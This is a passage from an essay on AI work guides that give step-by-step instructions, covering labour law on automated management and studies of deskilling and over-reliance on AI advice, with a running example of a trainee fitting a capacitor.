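Tripling the work hurt accuracy only among the people who walked behind, mostly because they missed picks. People in front were less bored whatever the workload. But they had less control than they thought, because the vehicle followed the same programmed route in both arrangements. They did gain a look at the next order and the freedom to decide when to read it, which is a small part of what the French pickers lost along with their paper lists.

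The sessions lasted about ten minutes, and Hosseini and colleagues didn't measure speed. The students earned course credits and lost nothing by being slow. An earlier experiment by Pasparakis, De Vries and De Koster, the model for theirs, found that people in front worked 8.3% faster but people behind made fewer errors, so the effect on accuracy isn't settled. The Hosseini experiment shows that the arrangement of the work can matter under a heavy load, but not whether the benefit would last under a bonus rule like the trainee's.

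### What the law offers in December 2026

If the employer's rules matter more than the guide's manner, workers need some way to change those rules. So far, the law gives a guided worker little help in contesting an ordinary instruction.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the employer to give this role to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the overseer could be a supervisor in an office, which would do little for the person wearing the headset.

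The Act treats AI at work as high-risk mainly when it influences hiring, promotion or dismissal, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance. An AI guide would probably qualify if it timed the trainee's visits and helped determine her bonus, but might not if it only told her which screw to turn.

These duties are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to workplace systems. Systems on the market by then will be exempt from most of the duties unless their makers significantly change the design, which gives a warehouse a reason to keep its old software.

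The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for a narrower group, people who find work through apps such as food delivery and taxi apps. Platforms must explain automated decisions that significantly affect these workers and have a human review those decisions on request. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. For platform workers who are employees, the directive also forbids automated systems that put undue pressure on them. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law, so courts have barely begun to interpret it. The directive normally doesn't cover a picker employed directly by a supermarket or a trainee at an ordinary repair company.

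EU data protection law already limits decisions that software makes about people without human involvement, but only if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, such as dismissal. It would not cover sending a worker to aisle 10.

Some American states regulate the quotas directly. California's law, in force since January 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota and the penalty for missing it. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. Workers can ask for their own speed data, and if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of such a request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

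These laws come closest to what supporters of this view want, because they address the penalties for slowing down. They are hard to enforce when an employer denies having a quota. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon disputed the fine, saying it has no fixed quotas and compares workers' performance with their colleagues'. The laws also cover only warehouses, so they wouldn't help the trainee.

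She could rely on older safety law if her employer told her to reach in beside a charged capacitor. EU countries must protect workers who leave their post because of serious and imminent danger, and US federal rules give narrower protection to someone who refuses a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. But these rules wouldn't protect her for spending ten minutes checking whether a label reads 35 or 45.

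### Choosing the pallet

People who care about design reasonably reply that quotas and bonuses change slowly, and somebody has to decide what the headset does in the meantime. INRS describes two warehouses that kept the voice system but gave pickers back some of the planning. One let them take as many pallets as they thought an order needed. At the other, each truck carried two pallets, and the picker chose which one to put each parcel on, based on the parcel's size, the quantity and how steady the pallets were.

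With two pallets, the picker can put a sack of rice that comes up late in the order on the lower one and save the other for light boxes, so the rice doesn't have to go on top of the biscuits. The sequence of picks and the daily target can stay the same. INRS gives no figures for the effect on rearranging or on injuries, so this remedy is promising but unproven.

Leaving this choice to pickers also makes practical sense, because they can see a parcel's shape at a glance. Govaere considered whether better software could plan the pallet instead. It could use the parcels' weights if somebody entered them, but it couldn't determine from a volume of 0.04 cubic metres whether a parcel is a cube or a long thin tube. In a field experiment on packers who depart from their instructions, some of the departures also came from things the software had missed.

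The designers can also draw an argument from Govaere's account of the pace. Each instruction prompted an answer and each answer triggered the next instruction, in what she calls a self-feeding race, although the headset did not force pickers to hurry. Bonuses gave them a reason to hurry, but the rhythm came from the design. A headset that gave several picks at once, or waited for the picker to ask for the next one, might slow the pace even if the bonus remained.

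This reply refutes the claim that design makes no difference. It gives less support to the idea that the guide's manner matters, if "manner" means only its tone, its reasons and its readiness to accept "no". Using two pallets helped because it gave pickers a decision to make, but it depended on an employer willing to allow that. A software company can build the option, but the warehouse may leave it switched off if the supermarket wants its parcels in shelf order and the warehouse wants the contract.

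The trainee's company could make a similar change. When she says she reads 45, the guide could stop the visit clock, save a picture of both labels and send her to the van. The company would pay for the ten minutes and not reduce her bonus. Managers will worry that technicians would stop the clock to smoke, and the example of the pickers in the break room suggests that some would. But those pickers were planning their work as they smoked, and the company could check a sample of the pictures to see whether the questions were reasonable. It could also follow another INRS suggestion and judge people on the quality of their work as well as the quantity. A technician whose repairs last through the summer would then earn more than one who always finishes in 40 minutes.

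None of this would help a trainee who looked at the old capacitor and noticed nothing. Stopping the clock removes the penalty for doubting an instruction, but she still has to recognize when to doubt it. If years of following a guide erode that ability, she won't take the pauses her employer is willing to pay for.

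## Does following directions weaken skill and judgment?

A year of following directions through the camera glasses could have affected people at the repair company in three ways. The trainee may never have learned to replace a capacitor herself, because the guide always worked out what to do. A colleague who was already good at the job may have lost some of that skill. And either of them may have become worse at noticing that a 35 should be a 45. Warnings about deskilling often combine these claims, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

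To test whether a guide hinders learning, researchers need to randomly assign beginners to practise with or without it, then test everyone unassisted, preferably some weeks later. To test whether it erodes existing skill, they need to measure what skilled people can do unassisted, give a random half the guide, and measure everyone unassisted again after months of use. Comparing the two halves lets researchers separate the guide's effect from that of other things, such as changes in workload.

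A test for weaker judgment has to include wrong instructions. Researchers would compare long-time users of a guide with similar people who hadn't used one. They would give both groups the same mix of right and wrong instructions, then count how many wrong ones each group caught and how many right ones it rejected. A test of skill can't replace this one, because a person can lack skill and still notice a mistake. The cook's nephew could see that the chicken was pink even though he couldn't run a kitchen with the screen off.

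### Drivers in a virtual maze

Navigation apps are a good place to look for long-term effects because so many people have followed them for years. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) estimated how many hours 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, had spent using GPS. They then had the drivers find their way around two virtual mazes without a navigation aid.

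In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. Drivers saw two paths at a time and had to learn which one led to a hidden object. They could learn where the path was ("a bit to the right of the pyramids") or just which way to turn ("when I see the pyramids, go left"). Either method worked until the researchers paired each path with a different neighbour. A path that had been on the left could then be on the right, so drivers who had learned only which way to turn made more mistakes.

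Going left at the sight of the pyramids is much like obeying a navigation app, and drivers with more GPS experience seemed to rely on this method slightly more. Lifetime hours of GPS use correlated at −0.22 with scores on the first test with new pairs, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Drivers who had used GPS more also drew poorer maps of the other maze (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks in it (−0.26). These correlations account for only 5 to 7% of the variation between people.

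Three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in map drawing (−0.52) and in their score on the second test with new pairs (−0.68). But GPS use was almost unrelated to the change in their score on the first such test (0.05). Dahmani and Bohbot hadn't planned the follow-up, all 13 had used GPS, and large correlations can easily arise by chance in such a small group. Across both parts of the study, 16 of the 55 correlations between GPS habits and maze performance were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce about three. The relationship is probably real, although many of the measures overlap.

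It is also possible that people use GPS more because they get lost easily. Dahmani and Bohbot think this unlikely, because drivers' ratings of their own sense of direction had almost no relationship with their hours of GPS use (0.07). But this argument only works if people know how well they navigate, and these drivers largely didn't. Their ratings didn't predict performance in one maze. In the other, drivers who rated themselves highly learned the original pairs faster but did worse on the new ones. Someone could have a poor memory for places, use GPS more for that reason, and still report an average sense of direction.

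The follow-up therefore offers some evidence that people lose a skill they once had, but it included only 13 people. Dahmani and Bohbot also suggest that heavy GPS users may rely less on the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, but they didn't examine anyone's brain.

### Do apps make poor navigators, or do poor navigators use apps?

In 2024 Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18 of them.

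| What the studies measured | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the surroundings | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding (choosing and following a route) | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The correlation with sense of direction is the largest and the hardest to interpret, because people who believe they have a poor sense of direction have a good reason to use GPS. Miola and colleagues think causation runs both ways, with poor navigators using GPS more and that use further weakening their navigation. This is plausible, but a correlation measured at one time can't show how much each effect contributes.

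The interval for the wayfinding result is wide enough to include a moderate harm or a moderate benefit. Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using GPS, so they measured assisted performance. In the ninth, Fajnerová and colleagues (2018) had people use augmented-reality glasses with GPS for about three hours a week and found no significant difference in their wayfinding after three months. This design is close to the right one for detecting a loss of skill, but three months is short, and Miola and colleagues judged the study to be at high risk of bias.

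PsyPost's *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* describes a study in which people used a map to find their way around new places. Yavuz, one of the researchers, said that if GPS were harmful, its heaviest users should have done worse, but "we find no effect at all." The researchers tested participants only once, so this result is also a correlation, and most participants were young adults in the United States.

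Experiments avoid reverse causation, because the researchers decide who uses GPS. Six of the experiments in the review tested what people knew about a place after travelling through it. GPS users knew less than the comparison group in two, about the same in two, and more in the other two. But in one of the last two, people could use the device during the test. In the other, GPS users drew more of the paths on a map but did no better on landmarks.

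In one of the experiments where GPS users did worse, Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk six routes with GPS, with a paper map, or unaided after an experimenter had shown them the way. At the end of each route, the GPS users were worse than the unaided group at pointing back to the start and drawing the route. However, the unaided group had walked each route twice.

These experiments support, though not consistently, the claim that people using GPS fail to learn the places they pass through. They can't show that anyone lost a skill, because most lasted a single session. Miola and colleagues rated 7 of the 23 studies as having a low risk of bias, 11 a moderate risk and 5 a high risk.

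### "Turn right at the church"

If people learn less about a place when they follow GPS, the cause could be following instructions at all, or following instructions that draw their attention to the wrong things. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the wording. Neither "turn right in 200 metres" nor "turn right at the church" leaves the driver anything to decide, but the second gives them a reason to look at the church.

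*Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems* used a driving simulator to compare standard directions with two versions that described landmarks at the turns. Drivers who heard about the landmarks learned more about their surroundings, drove just as well, and found the task no more demanding.

*Overcoming Spatial Deskilling Using Landmark-Based Navigation Assistance Systems* (2019) reports three further experiments. People who heard standard directions remembered landmarks along straight stretches of road better than landmarks at the junctions where they had to turn. Someone finding their own way would probably look hardest at the junctions, where they could take a wrong turn. The standard directions seem to have interfered with learning at those points.

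In *Landmark-based navigation instructions improve incidental spatial knowledge acquisition in real-world environments*, Wunderlich and Gramann (2021) tested the wording of directions on a walk through a real city. They measured memory with cued recall, giving people a prompt and asking what went with it. Walkers who had heard landmark-based directions did better than those who had heard standard ones. In a further experiment, they found a benefit two weeks after the walk.

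Directions can also help people work out where they are in the wider area. Krukar, Anacta and Schwering (2020) compared directions of this kind, called orientation instructions, with turn-by-turn instructions in *The effect of orientation instructions on the recall and reuse*. People given visual orientation instructions remembered more landmarks and drew better sketch maps than those given visual turn-by-turn ones, and they remembered no less about the route itself. Spoken orientation instructions also did better than spoken turn-by-turn ones.

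People in these experiments learned more without having to make decisions or sit through a lesson, which is encouraging for anyone designing a guide. For the trainee, the equivalent of "turn right at the church" might be "fit the one with the same number as the old one", which takes barely longer to say than "fit the 45" and directs her attention to the label. The experiments didn't involve repairs, though, so the comparison is only suggestive. They also tested memory of a route over two weeks, which doesn't show whether people keep a good sense of direction after ten years of using an app.

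### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used AI performed when it was off. The AI highlighted possible polyps on the screen but did not tell the doctor where to move the camera or what to do next.

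*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study looked only at colonoscopies they performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. If the earlier rate had continued, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

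The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the procedures. But they compared two periods, without a similar group of doctors who never used AI. The patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the clinics may have been busier. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

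According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used AI. This reduces the concern that they used it for difficult patients and not for easy ones, which would have made the unassisted procedures a misleading sample. It also makes the patients examined with and without AI in the later period more comparable, but it doesn't help with comparing the later period to the earlier one.

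Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may still have known how to recognise an adenoma. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to draw a box on the screen, and searched less carefully without it. That habit might reverse within a week, whereas a loss of skill could require retraining. Three months of detection rates can't show which happened, but either way, patients went home with undetected adenomas.

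Later evidence hasn't settled the question. In an analysis of 4,712 colonoscopies, adenoma detection in procedures without AI did not decline after doctors began using a similar tool. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved, while those who found few showed no significant change. That study was also observational, and the doctors switched between assisted and unassisted procedures, which may have helped them maintain their skills.

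The tool may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI detection scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

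The Polish result suggests a loss of skill, but other researchers still need to confirm it. It is also only indirect evidence about step-by-step guidance, because the doctors still steered the camera and decided what to remove. They had help only with searching, the skill that seems to have got worse. A guide that chose every action would take over much more of the work and could put more skills at risk, but this study can't show whether it would.

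### Puzzles with a help button

A recent experiment comes close to the design needed to show a failure to learn among beginners. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 American graduates puzzles that involved ordering six objects using five clues. Participants took a test alone for about eight minutes, practised for 20 minutes, and then took another test alone.

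The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One practised without help, and the other two could press a help button that revealed the correct position of one object without a reason, much as a terse guide might. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each press deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The "AI" was a simulation that always gave the right answer.

| Help during practice | Improvement from first test to last, in correct objects per minute | Time per puzzle in the last test |
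|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

People with cheap help improved least, though the differences in improvement were small enough to be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that they were slower in the last test, although all three groups were about equally accurate by then. Nobody needed help to get better at the puzzles. Of the 82 people with a help button, 33 never pressed it, which probably made the effect of the help look smaller.

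The experiment modestly supports the claim that easy help makes people learn less. It gives no evidence that people lost a skill, since all three groups improved.

Wu and colleagues also looked at how people used the help. For each puzzle, they calculated the share of time that a person spent working alone before asking, and they called the average across puzzles the "solo share". Their statistical model estimated each person's change in ability roughly as

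change = 0.67 − 0.53 × starting ability + 0.125 × solo share,

where starting ability and solo share are both measured relative to the average participant. The first number is the improvement expected of an average person. The second shows that people who started out weaker improved more. The third shows that people who spent more of their time working alone also improved more. By the researchers' estimate, one extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute practice went with 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last test.

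The number of times people pressed the button had no such relationship with improvement. Perhaps people who struggle with a puzzle before asking for help learn from the answer, while those who ask at once just copy it. But people chose when to ask, and those who waited longest may have been more interested in the puzzles. The estimate is also barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246.

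When Wu and colleagues used performance during practice to predict performance in the last test, their predictions were too high for people who had used help and too low for those who hadn't. A manager who judged trainees by their guided repairs would risk making the same mistake.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found similar evidence among programmers learning an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, AI help could weaken the programmers' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read code and find errors in it. But those who kept reasoning as they used the AI could preserve their learning, unlike those who left the reasoning to it. This is evidence that AI help can keep people from learning, but weaker evidence that how they used the AI made the difference, because keener or more able programmers may be more likely to keep reasoning.

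These findings seem to conflict with the trial in which hospital residents learned heart ultrasound better with on-screen guidance than without it. One explanation is that people in the two studies differed in how much they learned without help. In the puzzle experiment, people who used no help nearly doubled the number of objects they placed correctly per minute, so giving someone an answer could replace useful practice. The residents without guidance were no faster after two weeks than at the start, so a beginner who can't find the heart would lose little useful practice by following an arrow to it.

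This is another reason to reduce help over time, because the trainee is probably like those residents during her first week and more like the puzzle solvers a month later.

### What happens to judgment?

None of these studies measured whether people had become worse at catching a wrong instruction. The help in the puzzle experiment was always correct, so following it without thinking never led to a mistake. The GPS research tested memory and wayfinding. The colonoscopy study measured what doctors found with the tool off, so it doesn't show whether they noticed the tool's mistakes when it was on.

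The case for weaker judgment is therefore indirect. People need some knowledge or skill of their own to check an instruction against. A driver who has only a vague idea of where the airport is won't notice that the app is directing them to a different one. A doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas is less likely to find one that the AI has missed. Shen and Tamkin's result is perhaps the most relevant because finding errors in code is close to judgment, but debugging a program is still different from doubting the assistant that wrote it.

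Judgment may hold up better than skill. Some French warehouse pickers still knew what made a good pallet and went against their headset's instructions to build one. Someone who has followed a good guide through a hundred repairs has seen what a normal repair looks like. She may notice a mismatch sooner than she did in her first week if the guide has kept telling her to match the numbers, but she may have learned nothing that would help if it has only told her which part to pick up.

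I think a person's judgment is likely to decline when the guide compares the options as well as choosing one, but this is a guess. Testing it would require an experiment with planted errors.

### Does it matter if the tool is always there?

A defender of the terse guide could accept all the evidence of lost skill and reply that most of the loss is harmless. People carry their phones everywhere, so a poor memory for routes does them little harm. Danaher made the same point about his budgeting. Maintaining a skill that nobody needs also takes time away from other things.

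This is a good reply for a driver in a city with a charged phone. *Being where?*, a 2026 philosophy paper, also supports it, arguing that people's memory for places was patchy long before GPS and always depended on other people, shared habits and the features of the places themselves. On this account, how people use GPS matters more than whether they use it, since some follow the app passively while others combine it with what they know and can then do things they couldn't do before.

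But "always there" is a claim about how often the tool works, and one can put a number on how often it has to. Suppose a tool improves performance by *g* when it is on, and using it worsens performance by *l* when it is off. If people have it on for a share *a* of their work, they come out ahead overall only when

*a* × *g* > (1 − *a*) × *l*, which means *a* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If the fall of six percentage points in the Polish study is accurate, and the AI raised detection by six points when it was on, clinics would have to use it in more than half of all colonoscopies for overall detection to improve. If it raised detection by only two points, they would have to use it in more than three-quarters. A clinic that used it for every patient would be affected by the fall only if the AI broke down.

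Averages can also hide a rare failure that is bad enough to outweigh thousands of easy trips. Dahmani and Bohbot mention the Inuit, who traditionally find their way by the wind, snowdrift patterns and the sky. In parts of northern Canada, GPS may give the most direct route without accounting for safety, and a traveller who depends on the device could die if it stops working.

In the Inuit example, even a traveller whose device works perfectly has to recognise that the direct route is dangerous. A tool that is always available makes up for lost skill by doing the work itself, but it doesn't make up for lost judgment. People need judgment when the tool is on but wrong, and they will meet more of its mistakes as they use it more.

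## Do reasons help people notice a wrong instruction?

A reason can help the homeowner catch a wrong instruction if it points her to something she can check the instruction against. If the guide tells her to fit the 35-microfarad capacitor because the old one has the same number on it, she can look at the old one. But a reason can also make her more willing to follow an instruction, right or wrong, because it sounds like advice from someone who knows about air conditioners.

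Researchers have to include some wrong advice on purpose to tell whether a reason helps people check advice or merely reassures them. If the reason helps people check, they should reject more of the wrong advice and still accept the right advice. If it merely reassures them, they should accept more of both.

### Telling pilots what to do, or what is happening

A guide could also describe the situation and let the person decide what to do. Sarter and Schroeder compared the two approaches in a 2001 flight simulator experiment, summarised in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002).

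Ice on the wing or the tailplane can make an aircraft stall. Pilots generally respond to a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and to a tailplane stall by pulling back and retracting the flaps. The response to one can make the other worse. Pilots can't always see which they are dealing with, because the tailplane is often out of sight. In a survey of 386 airline pilots for the same project, 93% said they mainly detected ice by looking for it.

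Sarter and Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups. One group had a status display, which showed where ice had formed on the aircraft. Another had a command display, which showed what to do about it. The third had neither. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

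Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots with no display when the information was right, but worse when it was wrong, for example by stalling more often. Wrong information was particularly harmful when it came as a command, and when the pilot was unfamiliar with that kind of icing.

A likely explanation is that a pilot who reads "ice on the tailplane" still has to work out the response and can compare the message with the shaking in the controls, while a pilot who reads "pull back" can act without diagnosing anything. Errors in the status display still did harm, but less than errors in the command display. The experiment also didn't test a command shown with its diagnosis, which would have been closer to an instruction with a reason.

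Bragg and colleagues conclude that a command may be better for an urgent problem such as a stall, even if it occasionally leads to a wrong action, and that a status display may be better when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. By that rule, the guide was right to say "Stop. Hands out" to the trainee reaching towards a charged capacitor, but choosing the replacement is not that urgent.

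The guide could also say how sure it is, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In a later icing experiment with 30 instructor pilots, those who saw continual updates on the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people used an aid more accurately when they could see the basis for its advice, while seeing its confidence did not improve their accuracy. A guide that said "I'm 60% sure" would warn the homeowner that something may be wrong, but she would still have to work out what to look at.

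### When checking is as much work as the task

In the largest of these experiments, explanations reassured people more than they prompted them to check the AI's answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions). People with AI help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted the words or sentence that supported the answer in the reviews, and was a short written argument for the logic questions.

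Explanations didn't improve overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting its answer. People with explanations tended to do better when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they did worse when it was wrong.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about those, people who saw an explanation for its answer were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there, so participants soon learned to be wary of it.

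In the written comments the researchers analysed, 138 participants mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. More of them, 29, used the highlights to skim the review faster. For the beer reviews, one of the researchers wrote better-written explanations. Participants who saw these were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, though more of them rated its help as useful (70% compared with 57%).

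The team also tried presenting the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. A person who doubts an answer still has to find a better one. This is easier for the homeowner, because the label that shows her the 35 is wrong also shows her the right number.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for such disappointing results. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people who wanted to save effort accepted the answer. If that is right, explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone.

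They tested this in five studies with 731 people. In most of the studies, participants had to pick a maze's true exit from four possibilities. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about one time in five. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighted route made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on large ones, which were hard to solve alone.

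Other people saw the same route written as a list, such as "left, up, right, up". They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. The list contained everything they needed to find the mistake, but they would have had to trace it through the maze square by square. A spoken guide can easily give reasons like this, which are complete and accurate but take too much work to use.

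In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Designers can't make much use of this, because the software has to detect the error before it can colour the route blue, and a guide that detected it had misread the label would just correct itself. The ordinary highlighted route is a better model for designers. It helped because people already knew that a route can't go through a wall, and they could see the wall for themselves.

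Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. The trainee who loses $20 for a long visit has the opposite incentive, to follow instructions without taking time to check them.

### Holding back the answer

Another way to get people to check an AI's answer is to make them think before they see it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by estimating the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and so suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

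Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. In the first, they had to choose an answer, which they could then revise. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the AI. In the third, they saw its suggestion only if they pressed a button.

| When the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient to replace | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
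|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Designs that made people think first | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | n/a |

The share of right choices more than tripled with the designs that made people think first, but people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. The results for the three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a pause.

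The benefits also varied with people's "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong and people had to find both the ingredient to replace and its best replacement, those with a high need for cognition improved from 2% to 11% with the designs that made them think. For those with a low need for cognition, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient to replace. An easy check may therefore help people who don't enjoy effortful thinking almost as much as people who do.

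The designs that made people think first seemed more complex to them. On average, people did not like or trust these designs significantly less, but those who most liked and trusted the AI tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that chose its AI guide by customer ratings could easily pick one that reassures people instead of one that helps them catch mistakes.

Committing to an answer first doesn't necessarily help people learn, either. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions. People answered the first and third alone and the second with the AI's help, so the third tested whether they had learned the fact. The AI's explanations were short, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat".

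The table shows people's average improvement over the first question as a share of the improvement that was possible. The last column gives a comparison for learning, using questions where people were told only whether they were right.

| Help with the second question | Improvement with help | Learning | Learning without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
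| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only an explanation with no recommendation helped them learn more than they would have without the AI. A repeat with new participants had the same result. Someone who reads "choose the left meal, because avocados are a significant source of fat" can choose the left meal without thinking about avocados, but someone who reads only the fact about avocados has to use it to choose.

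The AI in these experiments was always right, so the results are evidence about learning, not about catching errors. The third question came within the same short session, so the results also don't show what people remembered a week later. In the explanation-only design, a green arrow pointed to the explanation instead of the answer, which may account for part of the effect. People with a high need for cognition again gained more, averaging a learning score of 0.39 compared with 0.26 for the rest.

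### Three ways to say "Fit the 35"

After misreading the label on the old capacitor, the guide might give the homeowner any of these instructions:

- "Fit the 35 microfarad part."
- "Fit the 35 because it suits this unit."
- "Fit the 35, which should match the number on the old part."

The first instruction is short and easy to follow, but she could catch the mistake only if she thought to compare the two capacitors herself.

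She can't check the second just by looking, although it sounds more helpful. To find out whether the capacitor suits the unit, she would have to find the model number and look up the specification, which might take ten minutes. If one such instruction in a hundred is wrong and a wrong part wastes two hours, a check that catches nine errors in ten saves only about 65 seconds on average, much less time than the check takes. She would be sensible to accept the reason without checking it, so it can only reassure her.

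Only the third instruction tells her where to look, so the same check takes about five seconds and is well worth making. The check works even though the guide is wrong about the 35, because the rule that the numbers should match doesn't depend on the guide's reading of the label. Like the wall in the maze, the number on the old part is something she can see for herself, and it doesn't change when the guide makes a mistake.

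In the third version, hearing "35" first may still affect what she reads on a dirty label. The experiment with the meals supports having her read out the old number before she hears the guide's reading, as she did in the earlier repairs. This takes almost no effort. Most people couldn't work out the right capacitor before hearing the guide's answer, but they can read a number. She is also more likely to remember the rule next time because she has to use it to choose the part, as people had to use the fact about avocados.

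A check like this can also lead her to reject a right instruction. Perhaps an earlier repairer fitted a 45 to a unit that needs a 35, and the guide took its 35 from the manufacturer's specification. The numbers wouldn't match, but the guide would be right. She should treat a mismatch as a reason to stop and find out more, not as proof that the 45 is correct. If a label on the unit lists the right value, the guide should direct her to it, because it is better evidence than the old part.

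### Reasons for someone whose hands are full

Most of this evidence comes from people at a screen who made a series of separate decisions at their own pace and could reread the explanation. The homeowner hears a reason once, while she is holding a tool and thinking about the next step. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, found that people become complacent about automated systems when other tasks compete for their attention. A reason that is easy to check on a screen may therefore be too much trouble to check while working inside an air conditioner. The icing experiment is closer to her situation because the pilots had to act while flying, but it had only nine pilots in each group. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that most research on how an aid's reliability and openness affect people has used aids that only diagnose a problem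 and don't advise what to do about it.

A live guide can also show its reason in a picture. *Generative Tutorial* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an augmented-reality system that generates an image of how the user's own workspace should look after the next step and a short video of the action. In a study with 24 people and four everyday tasks, participants did better work with this system than with guidance prepared in advance, and took less time between confirming one step and the next.

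An image of the finished step could be an excellent reason, because the person can compare it with their own result, but the image may be wrong. Before building the system, the researchers tested image and video generators on 15 kinds of physical task and found at least one problem in 67 of 86 images and 82 of 90 videos. In one image, the generator had combined two ingredients in the wrong container. Participants in the later study said that how closely a picture resembled their surroundings affected how much they trusted it. This is worrying, because a generator can reproduce someone's kitchen perfectly and still show the step done wrong. The researchers recommend giving priority to actions that are reversible, do little harm if they go wrong, and have a result the user can see.

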